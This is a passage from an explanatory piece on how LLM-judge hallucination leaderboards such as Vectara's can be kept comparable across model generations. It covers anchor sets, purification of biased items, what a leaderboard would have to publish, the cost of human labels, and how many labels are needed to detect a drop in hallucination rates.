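In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a comparable problem with training data. They trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to mathematics problems. Judges trained on older, weaker models' answers were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the answers of newer, stronger models. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on newer answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points and changed accuracy on older answers by −3.3 to +2.1 points. The results suggest that an operator can learn more about older models from newer models' examples than about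 newer models from older models' examples, although the study tested training data rather than anchor sets, and choosing between two answers rather than checking summaries.

A safer anchor would contain human-labeled responses from every generation on the board. At each update, the operator would add responses from the latest models and keep enough of the old ones to link the versions. If the two judges differ by 3 points on older responses and not at all on newer ones, the operator needs a separate correction for each generation.

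### Removing items that behave differently

Some anchor items will favour one generation. A judge might handle most articles well but wrongly flag newer models' summaries of technical manuals, because those models spell out abbreviations. Testers deal with such items by a process called purification:

1. They compare the groups on each item, matching cases of equal standing.
2. They remove the items on which one group has an advantage.
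3. They recalculate the matching score from the remaining items and test every item again, until the list stops changing.

If the matching uses the judge's own scores instead of human labels, purification can remove the wrong articles. Suppose the judge scores newer models 5 points too harshly on 70 of 100 anchor articles and fairly on the other 30. Compared with the average, the 30 fair articles seem to favour the newer models, so the operator might discard them and keep the 70 biased ones.

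Testing single articles is also hard, because each model usually writes only one summary per article. With ten models per generation, each article has only ten summaries per generation, too few to detect anything but a large difference. An operator would do better to test groups of articles, such as legal texts or very long ones. Removing a group from the anchor makes the link fairer, but the link then doesn't account for that kind of article. If manuals, for example, are removed from the anchor but kept on the leaderboard, the judge's bias on manuals stays in the published rates.

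### What a leaderboard would have to publish

Fiedler proposes a reporting checklist for judge-based evaluations. It includes whether scores are raw or corrected, which models supplied the labels, the judge's error rates on each model, and an interval for the difference between models in sensitivity + specificity − 1. Zhu similarly asks for the rates at which a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects, with intervals that keep responses to the same question together. For a trend across generations, a reader would need at least the following:

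- the version of the judge, its prompt and its threshold, and the version of the articles and the candidates' prompt, with the date of every change
- for each model, the number of responses scored, flagged and refused
- for each generation, a random sample of responses with human labels, reported as four counts: hallucinated and flagged, hallucinated and passed, consistent and flagged, consistent and passed
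- the definition of hallucination that the annotators used, and how often they agreed
- at every change of judge or articles, both old and new scores for several models from different generations

The four counts matter most because a reader can use them to calculate sensitivity, specificity, and either correction with its interval. An operator such as Vectara could publish them and still keep its collection of articles private. Outsiders couldn't rescore the responses without the text, but the operator could let an auditor do so.

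The main objection is the cost of the human labels. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues note in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* that labels are especially expensive when the work needs experts, as with clinical text. Vectara's longest articles are about 24,000 words, which would take about an hour and a half to read at 250 words a minute. A leaderboard that added 50 models a year and labelled 400 responses from each would need 20,000 labels a year, or twice that with two annotators per response.

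One proposed way to avoid this cost is to replace people with several imperfect judges. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows that an evaluator can estimate each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the judges, provided that their errors are independent after accounting for the true label and known features of the text. The method works even if all the judges are biased, and to different degrees. But judges from different makers often share mistakes, and the method can't detect an error that all of them miss for a reason nobody recorded.

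A more practical way to reduce labeling is to label only what a particular claim requires. To test whether hallucination has fallen between two generations, annotators can label responses from a few representative models in each, rather than from every model on the board. Smaller drops require more labels. Annotators would need about 140 randomly chosen responses per generation for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 15% to 5%. For a drop from 1.8% to 1.4%, the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Vectara's old board, they would need about 15,000 per generation, roughly twice the number of articles in Vectara's current collection.
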